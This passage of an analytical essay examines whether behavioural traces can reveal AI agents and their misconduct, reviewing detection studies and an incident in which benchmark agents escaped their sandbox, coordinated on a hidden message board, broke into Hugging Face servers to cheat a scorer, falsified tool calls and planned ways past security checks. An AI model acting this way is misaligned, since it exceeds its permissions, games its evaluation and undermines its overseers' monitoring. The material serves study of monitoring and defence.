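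odds of an agent after seeing the signs = odds before × P(signs | agent) / P(signs | person or script).

The last fraction is how many times more likely the signs are if the attacker is an agent than if it is not. Suppose each sign is three times as common among agents as among other attackers. If the signs occur independently of each other, all five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. But if a single habit produces all five, seeing them together multiplies the odds by little more than three.

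Some of the signs probably share a cause. Each of the eight sessions seems to have carried one self-contained block of commands. A person or program working this way sees no prompt between results, can't press a key to continue, and has to reconnect to the database each time. This alone could explain the separators, the bundled queries and the disabled paging. It doesn't explain the capped output or the discarded errors, so the five signs together are still stronger evidence than any one of them, but probably much weaker than five independent signs would be.

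Neither probability in the fraction is known for all five signs. Logs of honest agents help estimate the numerator for bundling, since 84% of shell calls in Claude Code and 29% in Codex ran several programs. Estimating the denominator would require collecting sessions by human attackers and by scripts on similar servers and counting the same signs. Clark doesn't make this comparison and gives only a judgement about how people and scripts usually behave.

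An agent is still a natural explanation of the May intrusion. The planning note and the reuse of fresh results are hard to explain with a fixed script. They are easier to explain if a person asked a chatbot for each block of commands and pasted it in. In that case the commands would show a model's usual patterns because a model wrote them, but no agent would have been running. An interval of 8 to 22 seconds leaves little time for copying text back and forth but doesn't rule it out.

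Logs from the attacker's side can settle such questions. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, obtained some in a case it published in July 2026, after an attacker's agent accidentally made its home folder public, including its session logs. The logs record DeepSeek, a Chinese model, running in a scaffold called Hermes Agent on 7 May. It looked for vulnerable systems and switched to a new target when an attempt failed. It sampled about 100 systems from a list of 25,209 exposed ones and probed roughly 40. Unit 42 suggests that this was "likely to conserve AI compute", but quotes no log entry that gives the reason.

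The same attacker also broke into 11 marimo notebooks by hand, through the flaw that the intruder in Sysdig's case used, so the use of that flaw is not evidence of an agent.

Confirmation can also come from the company that runs the model, as it did after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, discusses that intrusion. Sysdig has since attributed further intrusions to agents, including an extortion operation it calls JADEPUFFER. These attributions would be more convincing if someone could check at least one against the attacker's own records.

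### Experiments with known agents

Researchers who run the agents themselves know the right answer, so they can measure how often a method finds it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues did this for encrypted internet traffic in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (October 2025). They wanted to know what an eavesdropper, such as someone on the same Wi-Fi network, could learn about a person's use of ChatGPT without reading the text. Encryption hides the content of messages, but not the timing, direction or size of each data packet.

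The team chose 50 popular custom versions of ChatGPT, each with its own instructions and tools, and wrote 150 prompts for each to trigger its main functions. A program then used these agents through a web browser while other software recorded the traffic. The team kept 7,311 recordings after removing unsuitable ones. They divided each recording into 1,800 equal slices of time and counted the packets and bytes travelling in each direction during each slice. They trained a neural network on most of the recordings and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten different splits.

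The network distinguished five activities with 94.1% accuracy: calling an outside service, analysing material, generating an image, directing the user to another website, and replying in plain text. It also identified which of the 50 agents was in use 86.7% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing. For the five activities, the paper gives two different macro F1 scores (a measure that weights each activity equally), 92.4% in the main text and 88.9% in the supplement. Either score is high enough to show that timing and volume reveal a good deal about what an agent is doing.

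Much of this comes from the tools. Generating an image, for example, causes a wait followed by a large burst of data, whether or not anyone is trying to save tokens. Zhang and colleagues also favoured agents with distinctive tools and left out those that behaved like plain ChatGPT, which probably made the task easier. Their eavesdropper sits between the user and ChatGPT, so it sees different traffic from a defender whose server an agent is attacking. They compared agents only with each other, not with scripts or people working by hand, and none of the agents were misbehaving.

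*Say Shibboleth* comes closer to an outside defender's position and to the effects of cost. How a scaffold limits and schedules tool calls affects the requests a server receives, and Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy that reveals some of these effects. It leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up or moves on to something else. It also invites the visitor to check several machines and records whether the checks overlap, since overlap suggests parallel calls. Another test, unrelated to cost, uses the way some scaffolds hide passwords from the model.

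Using rules written before the attacks, the team identified the correct scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. About half of the correct identifications were based on clear evidence. The rest relied on weaker evidence that the model's own choices could also have produced, such as setting its own time limit. Pasquini and colleagues also cite an earlier system, Trace, which identified the model family in 98% of sessions from shell commands alone. Trace only had to distinguish between seven models, all attempting the same type of task.

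These results support one part of the view by showing that an agent's limits and habits can leave traces on a server that has no access to its tool calls. They don't show whether the same traces would distinguish agents from people. *Say Shibboleth* assumes that the attacker is an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies the model behind a browsing agent from the actions and timings that a website records, likewise assumes that the site has already ruled out a human visitor by some other method.

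## The view that these traces reveal the software and not the intent

An honest agent faces the same costs as a misbehaving one. If both run the same model in the same scaffold, they have the same reasons to bundle commands and shorten output, so a monitor can't use those habits to tell them apart. The bundling in the University of Washington's logs, for instance, came from ordinary software development. On this view, the signs Clark found in the May intrusion show at most that an agent was at work, which an operator watching its own agents already knows.

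Operators sometimes explicitly ask agents to bundle commands. The tool guidelines in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) include the instruction to "pack independent commands together" whenever one command doesn't depend on another's output. Their examples of a typical batch include listing folders and reading several files at once, which is also how an intruder might start exploring an unfamiliar server.

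Honest agents can resemble intruders in other ways. Sophos, a security company, describes an agent that tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Security software blocked it. The agent tried again a second later with a different output location, and ten minutes after that it tried several more variations before switching to another Windows tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos comments that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

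Whether this agent was harmless depends on what its operator had allowed, which can't be determined from the commands. If the operator meant the block to prevent such downloads, an agent that keeps looking for a way around it is misbehaving, even if it only needs Python for its task.

### Detecting browsing agents by their mouse events

The delays that encourage agents to bundle commands might also give them a recognisable rhythm. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on web browsing in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* They predicted that an agent would pause while the model processed the page and planned its next steps, then carry out a burst of actions. The gaps between actions should therefore fall into two groups, under a second within a burst and over a second between bursts.

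The team recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled the Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used library for automating browsers. The ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in and following links on Wikipedia. The team compared these sessions with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and with simulated bots, whose behaviour it drew from statistical distributions.

Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers on the same data to tell people from bots, then tested them on the agent sessions. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agents as human. A transformer, which is a more complex network, classified 34.5% as human, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 30.0% as human. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, classified every agent as a bot. Whether an agent passed for a person therefore depended heavily on the algorithm.

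The agents didn't seem to closely resemble either people or bots. The network had only those two labels, and on average it gave the agents a 63% probability of being bots, so the 39.1% doesn't mean that they behaved like people. When the team added a third label and trained classifiers on examples of agents, three types of classifier identified every agent in the test data, with no false alarms, in all ten repetitions.

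The team built four measures to capture the predicted rhythm: the variance of the gaps between actions, the share of gaps longer than a second, the share shorter than a second, and the delay before the first action. To find the smallest set of measures that still worked, it started with 17 measures of behaviour and repeatedly removed the one whose removal hurt the classifier least. All four rhythm measures were gone by the tenth removal, and the classifier still found every agent. The last two measures were how often mouse-movement events occurred and how much click length varied.

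These two measures work because of how Playwright operates a browser. A person using a mouse makes many small movements, and their clicks vary in length. Playwright sends commands directly to the browser, so few or no movements precede a click, the scroll wheel never turns, and the clicks all last about the same time. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their detector recognises automation software, not the way an agent thinks. If so, it would probably classify an ordinary Playwright script as an agent. They couldn't check this because the bots in their experiment were simulated.

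The removals show only that the other measures carried enough information without rhythm, not that agents have no rhythm. Two of the four rhythm measures also carried almost the same information, since the share of gaps above a second and the share below it add up to one. An early removal is weak evidence of how informative a measure is by itself, because the ninth measure removed was one that the paper elsewhere calls the most discriminative of all.

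Two further tests give better evidence that detection didn't depend on rhythm. In one, the team dropped the four rhythm measures together with everything that reflected the task, such as typing speed, and the classifiers still found every agent. In the other, it disguised the agents' mouse movements with increasing care:

| Disguise | Sessions | Agents found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,025 | 100% |
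| Movements and delays generated by simple rules | 150 | 100% |
| Movements generated by a neural network trained on human recordings | 300 | 100% |
| The same, with human-like timing and small tremors added | 300 | 100% |
| Replayed recordings of real people | 524 | 100% |

The team also worked out the actions for the replays in advance, so there were no pauses for the model to think and no such rhythm to detect. About 70% of the undisguised sessions had been used as training data, so the result on the 1,274 disguised sessions is more convincing.

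The study covers one model and one automation library, and Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector to miss agents that control a computer by other means. Part of the difference in mouse activity between the human recordings and the agents could also come from the task, since people solving a CAPTCHA move the mouse almost constantly, whereas someone reading an article may hardly touch it. *FP-Agent* (2026) avoids this problem by having people and seven browsing agents do the same three tasks on a purpose-built website: booking a flight, shopping and using a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour still separated the agents from the people and from each other.

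Neither experiment provides evidence about intent. Every agent in the Munich study was doing a harmless task, so the classifiers had no misbehaviour to learn from.

### Ordinary programs that behave like agents

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how a company could find agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. Software on such a computer can see which programs are running, what other programs they start and which services they contact. Canale and Soulis divide this evidence about a program p into two parts:

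x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)).

β is the program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. ι is identity, meaning which software it is and which services it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector f that looks only at behaviour has to treat them alike, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

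Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial, and its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs are nearly twins. The researchers ran 12 synthetic agents and nine benign programs five times each on one laptop. Most of the agents were short scripts that used an invalid key to contact a real model provider every five seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell. Three of the benign programs were twins, which ran the same scripts but contacted a software registry or a Microsoft service instead. The other six did ordinary development work, such as compiling a program.

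Canale and Soulis compared their own tool, Agent Detector, with two simple behavioural rules. Both rules checked for a program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell, but one applied only to interpreters such as Python and the other to any program. Agent Detector also checks whether the service at the other end of the connection is known to provide a language model.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other benign programs flagged, of 6 |
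|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule for interpreters | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The other false alarm came from installing a JavaScript package, a routine job that downloads files and runs shell commands. On the laptop itself, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program that displays files and folders.

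Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same programs, and the tool found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. In a separate test, it missed an agent that reached its model through a service not on the tool's list, although both behavioural rules flagged that agent. The experiment used nine benign programs chosen by the researchers, so it can't show what the false-alarm rate would be at a real company.

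The experiment also provides less evidence about cost pressure than the twins might suggest. The synthetic agents repeated a fixed loop with no model making decisions, so they could not choose to bundle commands or shorten output as a real agent would. The results show that two crude rules fail. Canale and Soulis accept that a better behavioural detector could use finer detail, such as how soon a command follows the end of a model's reply, but they leave that to future work.

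The argument about twins is harder to answer for misbehaving agents. Checking identity distinguishes a model provider from a software registry, but two copies of Claude Code contact the same provider and run the same software. If both read a password file, one with permission and one without, their behaviour and identity can match exactly, and the only difference is what the operator allowed. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about unapproved agents, whose actions are usually what their users asked for.

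A misbehaving agent often has to do something an honest one would not, such as opening a file unrelated to the task. A monitor can catch this by comparing the agent's commands with the request. This evidence comes from what the agent did, and it would be just as strong if the agent had sent its commands slowly and one at a time.

### Recognising the model behind an agent

Timings and commands can still reveal a lot about the software. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi and colleagues had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon, all in the same scaffold. A small program on each page recorded every click, scroll and key press and when it happened. A classifier then predicted which model had produced each record. Its average F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 73% to 79% across four sets of tasks, compared with about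 7% for guessing. For the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, F1 reached 96%.

Timing was the most useful information, especially how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the agent initially took to act. This fits the Munich results, because Lugoloobi and colleagues' scaffold also controlled the browser through Playwright. All 14 models therefore shared the mouse patterns that separate automation from people, which left timing as the best way to tell the models apart. Adding random delays between actions made an existing classifier much less accurate. It largely recovered after retraining on delayed sessions, by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked.

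The scaffold influences the pattern as much as the model does. The team ran six of the models in two scaffolds. A classifier trained and tested in the same scaffold scored between 80% and 83%, but one trained in one scaffold and tested in the other scored between 10% and 21%, about the same as guessing among six. Training on both brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. The classifier therefore learns to recognise a particular model in a particular scaffold.

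Trace's 98% success rate on decoy servers indicates that shell commands also identify models. Trace would probably do worse in practice, partly because its test included only one model from each family, as Pasquini and colleagues point out. *AgentTrace* (2026) instead gives an agent text that makes its tool calls fail, then identifies the model from how the agent repairs them.

In all these studies, the classifier's task was to identify the model. This could expose an unapproved agent, for example if a company uses only Claude and a session on its network looks like GPT-5.4, but it would not reveal whether an approved agent was exceeding its permissions.

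### What a match is worth

An outside defender also faces the problem that people and ordinary scripts may show the same pattern. Speed is the clearest example. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017 and blogs as MalwareTech, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that automated attacks were fast long before language models existed. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Language models are among the slowest forms of automation. Hutchins estimates that an empty server on the internet would probably record hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day.

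Hutchins criticises companies that sell AI defences and doesn't discuss how to identify agents. But if ordinary scripts are this fast and this common, a fast visitor is far more likely to be a script than an agent.

Even a pattern that is rare among other visitors can mislead if agents are rarer still. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a server's visitors are agents and the rest are people, and that the pattern appears in 84% of agent sessions and 2% of human ones. Out of 10,000 visitors, 84 of the 100 agents and 198 of the 9,900 people would show the pattern. Only 84 of the 282 matches are agents, so a visitor who matches has about a 30% chance of being one.

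That is a large increase from 1%, but most matches are still people. The chance that a match is an agent also depends strongly on what share of visitors are agents and how often people show the pattern, which a defender may not know. If agents made up 10% of visitors, the chance would be 82%, and if they made up 0.1%, it would be 4%. If agents were 1% of visitors but only one person in a thousand showed the pattern, it would be 89%.

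The calculation is different for an operator watching its own agents. Suppose ten of its 10,000 sessions involve misbehaviour, and 84% of honest and misbehaving sessions alike show the pattern. About 8 misbehaving sessions and 8,392 honest ones match. The chance that a matching session involves misbehaviour is 0.1%, the same as for any session. In the odds formula from the previous section, the pattern multiplies the odds by one, and adding more patterns that are equally common in both groups doesn't help.

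The objection is therefore strongest where honest agents are common, such as on a public website or among a company's own agents. It matters much less on a system that no agent should be using. In Sysdig's case, whoever copied the database was an intruder, whether a person, a script or an agent, so the defender didn't need to identify the software to know that something was wrong.

### Departures from an agent's usual pattern

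A defender of behavioural signatures can reply that an operator could compare each session with earlier sessions of the same agent, rather than look for patterns that all agents share. If an agent usually bundles six commands into a call and suddenly starts sending them one by one, it may be doing something other than its usual work.

This would answer the objection if such departures were more common in misbehaving sessions than in honest ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that departures occur in half of the ten misbehaving sessions and in 1% of the 9,990 honest ones. The monitor would flag about 105 sessions, five of them misbehaving. Only about 5% of flagged sessions would still involve misbehaviour, but a reviewer could find half of the misbehaving sessions by reading 105 of the 10,000 sessions.

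Keeping false alarms down to 1% would require honest agents to behave consistently, but their behavior varies considerably with the task. In *Known By Their Actions*, a classifier trained to tell models apart on one set of Wikipedia questions scored only 41% to 50% on another set, compared with 75% to 79% when the training and test questions came from the same set. When training and testing were split between Wikipedia and Amazon, the score fell to between 26% and 30%. In a smaller test with four models, rewriting the prompt to prescribe a browsing procedure cut the score from 92% to 44%. The classifier often mistook one model for another when the task or prompt changed, even though none of the agents was misbehaving.

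Settings and tools add further variation. Badertdinov and Golubev found that a higher effort setting can greatly increase the number of actions an agent takes. Tool running times vary widely in the logs Zhu and colleagues collected, so a long gap between two commands may mean only that a test was running. An operator's monitor can allow for this variation, but an outside defender usually can't.

An operator also knows the model, scaffold, prompt and effort setting, so it can compare a session with others of the same kind. More varied examples in the baseline help too. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on both sets of Wikipedia questions, its scores returned to between 77% and 81%.

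An experiment in the same study comes close to testing the reply. The team left one model out of the training data and checked whether the classifier could recognise that model's sessions as unfamiliar. The score was the probability that the classifier would rate a random unfamiliar session as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. Most models scored above 60%, and GPT-5.4 reached 84% on one set of tasks. Seed 2.0 Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored below 50% on three of the four sets.

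These scores are well below what the invented example requires. Catching half of the misbehaving sessions with 1% false alarms corresponds to a score of about 95%, if the strangeness of both kinds of session follows bell curves of equal width. This experiment also tested a switch to a different model. A misbehaving agent is still the same model in the same scaffold, so its pattern might change less.

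Misconduct can also be brief. An agent that reads one forbidden file during a long task might leave only a few unusual events among hundreds of ordinary ones. In *Known By Their Actions*, models were harder to identify from short records, with an average score of 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

A departure can also have innocent causes, some of which affect every session at once. For example, an upgrade to a model with a different default effort level could change the patterns of all of an operator's agents on the same day. A direct test of the reply would hold such causes constant by running the same agent on the same tasks, with and without a reason to exceed its permissions. It would then measure whether the agent's bundling and timing differed between the two conditions by more than they normally do between honest runs.

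## The view that cost pressure hides misconduct

An agent that saves calls and tokens can leave its operator with a poorer record of what it did. When it bundles actions into one call, the operator has to approve or refuse them all together, and when it shortens output, it keeps evidence out of the log. Calls are also so cheap and quick that agents can make more of them than people have time to read, so on this view a harmful command can escape notice even when it is in the log.

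These problems partly offset each other, because bundling leaves fewer entries to read but makes each one harder to judge.

### One decision for many commands

Suppose one of the ten checks from the earlier example opens a file of passwords. If the agent makes a separate call for each check and the operator requires approval for every call, a reviewer judges that command on its own. If the agent bundles all ten checks into one call, the reviewer has to spot the command among nine others and then approve or refuse all ten. After a refusal, the agent has to write a new call while the user waits, so a reviewer in a hurry has some reason to approve.

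Bundling also removes the chance to step in partway. With separate calls, a reviewer who sees a worrying third result can stop the agent before the fourth command. A bundle runs all ten commands within seconds, and a monitor reading the log sees them only after they have all run.

In the University of Washington's logs, a shell call runs an average of 5.6 programs in Claude Code and 1.5 in Codex. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each call would have less than a second per program in Claude Code and more than three in Codex. The number of programs can also understate what a call does. A one-line loop can repeat a command for a thousand files, and a reviewer has to understand even a small Python program to know what it will change.

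A bundle is sometimes easier to judge than separate calls. Reading a customer file and sending data to an outside address might each look routine, so a reviewer who considers them separately might approve both. The combination is hard to miss when both actions are in a single call. Frequent approvals are also tiring, and a person who has just approved nine harmless commands may not read the tenth carefully.

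Software can split a bundle into separate commands for review, as Zhu and colleagues did to count them, but this doesn't restore the pauses between them. The logs discussed so far don't show how often reviewers miss a harmful command in a bundle.

### What shortened output leaves out

An operator's log normally contains what each tool returned to the model. If the agent asks for the first 40 rows of a 1,000-row table, the log contains only those rows. If the agent discards error messages and is denied access to a file, the log contains the attempt to open it but not the denial, so a monitor may be unable to tell whether the attempt succeeded.

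Permission errors are useful evidence because an agent that exceeds its permissions tends to run into them. Ten "permission denied" messages in a row would worry most reviewers. If the agent bundles the ten attempts into one tool call and discards the errors, the same activity might produce a single log entry with no output.

Shortened output mainly harms the operator's monitor, which otherwise has a better view than an outside defender. The defender's server can still record a request it refused, whether or not the agent reads the refusal. If the agent downloads the whole table and trims it afterwards, the server can record that it sent 1,000 rows, while the operator's log contains only 40.

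The operator can't treat missing output as suspicious in itself, since honest agents shorten their output too.

### More events than people can read

Reading a step can cost more than producing it. The median step in the Washington logs cost seven cents. A reviewer who earned $50 an hour and spent 30 seconds on each step would cost 42 cents per step, six times as much. The wage and reading speed are invented, but a reviewer who also read the results closely would probably need longer. A typical step took about seven seconds, so this reviewer would soon fall behind even one busy agent.

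The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, is a good test of whether such volume hides misconduct in practice. OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were its own agents. Both OpenAI, as the operator, and Hugging Face, as the outside defender, have published accounts.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit a known flaw in a program. The agents had no direct internet access but could install software from an internal package repository. Many tasks were probably impossible, because 198 of the 898 had defeated every model so far. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

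Some began leaving each other messages in the repository. On 8 July, they exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet, where they looked for material about their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into its production servers between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

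OpenAI's security tools raised two alerts before the break-in and one after it:

| Date | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, which is a scan for network services that accept connections | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Trouble with the package repository, which had failed under the agents' traffic | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the repository offline and blocked the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
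| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company uses language models to sort its security signals, and several of those signals together pointed to a break-in. It shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so the change suggests that the original response was too slow.

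### What the 17,600 actions measure

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. At 30 seconds per entry, reading every action would take a person 147 hours, and reading one entry per cluster would take 52 hours.

Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the actions failed. A reviewer would have had to find the few that mattered among thousands that failed. Even an alarming command could be harmless. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to its cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

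The agents' average pace was less extraordinary than their total number of actions. Over the four and a half days, they took one recorded action every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. A few people could match that for an hour but would struggle to sustain it for days.

The 17,613 actions are also a better measure of the investigators' task than of the stream of events that Hugging Face's live monitors had to search. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline behind the replay, draws on logs from an outside code sandbox that the agents had used. By noze's daily counts, 28% of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

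### Why the alerts did not stop the agents

The number of events explains little of what went wrong at OpenAI. Responders investigated the alert of 27 June and discovered that agents were using the package repository as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Staff then judged that the run could continue. If the problem had been too many events, the important alerts would probably have gone unread.

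The response on 5 July was stronger, but it dealt with the repository more than with the agents. OpenAI rebuilt the repository and removed the shared credentials that agents had abused, then let cyber evaluations resume two days later. The agents found another flaw within a day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it in June. As early as May, an internal team had seen an agent using such a board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

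To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI also ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The agents had neither the production system prompts, which tell a model to stay within its permissions, nor the automatic review of risky tool calls.

OpenAI already used software to check the written reasoning of some agents, but mainly those its staff used for coding. The system it now uses for research tests was not running in July. OpenAI could in principle have monitored the agents' reasoning as they planned the attack, but it had not set up a monitor to do so.

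According to the published timeline, people saw clear warnings and underestimated them. That is a simpler explanation than volume, though volume may have made it harder for responders to grasp how many agents were involved.

### Whether the agents bundled commands or shortened output

The public record doesn't show whether these agents bundled commands or capped their output. OpenAI describes the steps of the attack but not the individual tool calls. Hugging Face's timeline gives representative examples of commands, but they were chosen to explain the attack and can't establish how common either habit was. The clusters contain 2.8 actions on average, but this doesn't measure bundling because a cluster of related actions isn't necessarily a single tool call.

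The agents were also under less pressure to save tokens than most agents are. OpenAI gave some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, because it wanted to measure their maximum abilities. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. In this case, large budgets seem to have contributed more to the misconduct than pressure to save tokens did.

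The limits that most clearly shaped the record made agents split one action into many, the opposite of bundling. In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Alex Forman and other outside investigators reconstructed part of the attack from public web links. The agents' internet access was initially so restricted that they stored scripts in fragments, each behind its own link and meaningless on its own. The investigators found almost a million links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data.

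The message board was similar. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1.2 million entries. Over a million of them were fragments of just 5,855 files, an average of 179 per file. Raw event counts can therefore greatly overstate how much a reviewer has to read, if the reviewer has software to reassemble the files.

### Using AI to read the record

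Hugging Face handled the volume of logs by giving them to AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from what the company called decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

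Two staff from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, faced a larger task. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

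Using AI analysts made the investigation possible but added sources of error. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent-sounding description, the analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, since the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for the team to check fully.

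Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its environment had reset. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the team that it couldn't add these with the time and computing power available, so the team had to estimate them. An operator can record exactly when each call happened, but the records that investigators receive may not include this information.

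METR also found that agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small and obvious tests, but METR could not exclude subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. Tampering also differs from trimming output to save tokens, which doesn't put anything false in the log.

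### What the agents were trying to do

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to cheat on the benchmark. They already had a way to work out the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) calls the attack an offshoot of this wider effort to cheat.

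Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Ethical doubts occasionally made an agent hold back, but rarely changed what the group did. No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

The agents often planned how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. This makes it less likely that they produced thousands of failed actions to hide their real activity. The actions that Hugging Face took for decoys may mostly have been unsuccessful attempts. METR is cautious about its finding about hiding from people, because it depends on the same AI analysts.

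All these agents were misbehaving by the definitions used here. Those that tried to deceive the scorer were also hiding something from part of the system that oversaw them. This is close to scheming, but they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. The volume of their activity did not depend on any intention to conceal it.

### How volume helped the defenders

High volume also makes misconduct easier to notice. The June alert came from a scan that touched many network services, and the July alert followed a failure the agents caused by overloading the repository. A slower group of agents might have triggered neither. Hugging Face recognised the break-in by connecting several signals, and an intruder that did less would probably have produced fewer.

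A simple formula describes the effect. If each action has a chance q of triggering an alert, independently of the others, then

P(at least one alert) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ for n actions.

Suppose that q, the chance that a single action triggers an alert, is one in 10,000. If alerts are independent, a misbehaving agent has about a 1% chance of triggering at least one alert in 100 actions and about an 83% chance in 17,613 actions. Real alerts aren't independent, since one unusual technique can trigger many at once, but more activity still gives a monitor more opportunities to detect misconduct.

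Each tool call by an honest agent is also a chance for a false alarm. At one false alarm per 10,000 calls, the 433,000 tool calls in the Washington logs, which came from 43 developers, would have produced about 43. A company with 10,000 similar developers would get about 10,000 over the same ten months, or more than 30 a day. If a real attack triggered a single alert, someone would have to recognise it among these false alarms.

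High volume also did not reliably produce alerts in the case itself. The agents sent most of their 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, but OpenAI's next reported alert came on 19 July and concerned an unusual type of request rather than the number of requests.

The volume was more useful after the attack, because it left so much evidence. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. More than two months after the attack, Forman and colleagues found a collection of links that were still publicly accessible. Hugging Face confirmed that the contents matched material it already had, but it had not known about the collection.

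Such a reconstruction can establish what happened and which credentials to replace, but it can't prevent the theft. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several machine clusters in less than 13 hours. Even an analysis that takes hours instead of days may finish too late unless it starts during the attack.

### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have caught the agents

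OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the conduct. If this is right, the case mainly shows what can happen when those safeguards are missing, and is weaker evidence about the limits of monitoring. OpenAI makes this argument separately for several safeguards, with stronger evidence for some than for others.

The classifiers for dangerous cyber work would have flagged the agents' high-risk output on ExploitGym as unsafe. METR thinks they would likely also have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it did not assess this. But ExploitGym asks agents to exploit software, so a classifier that flags such work would also flag agents doing the task as intended, and could stop the test without distinguishing honest agents from misbehaving ones.

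In preliminary experiments, Codex's scaffold and system prompt reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99%. This is evidence that these safeguards can prevent misconduct, but not that a monitor would notice the misconduct that remains.

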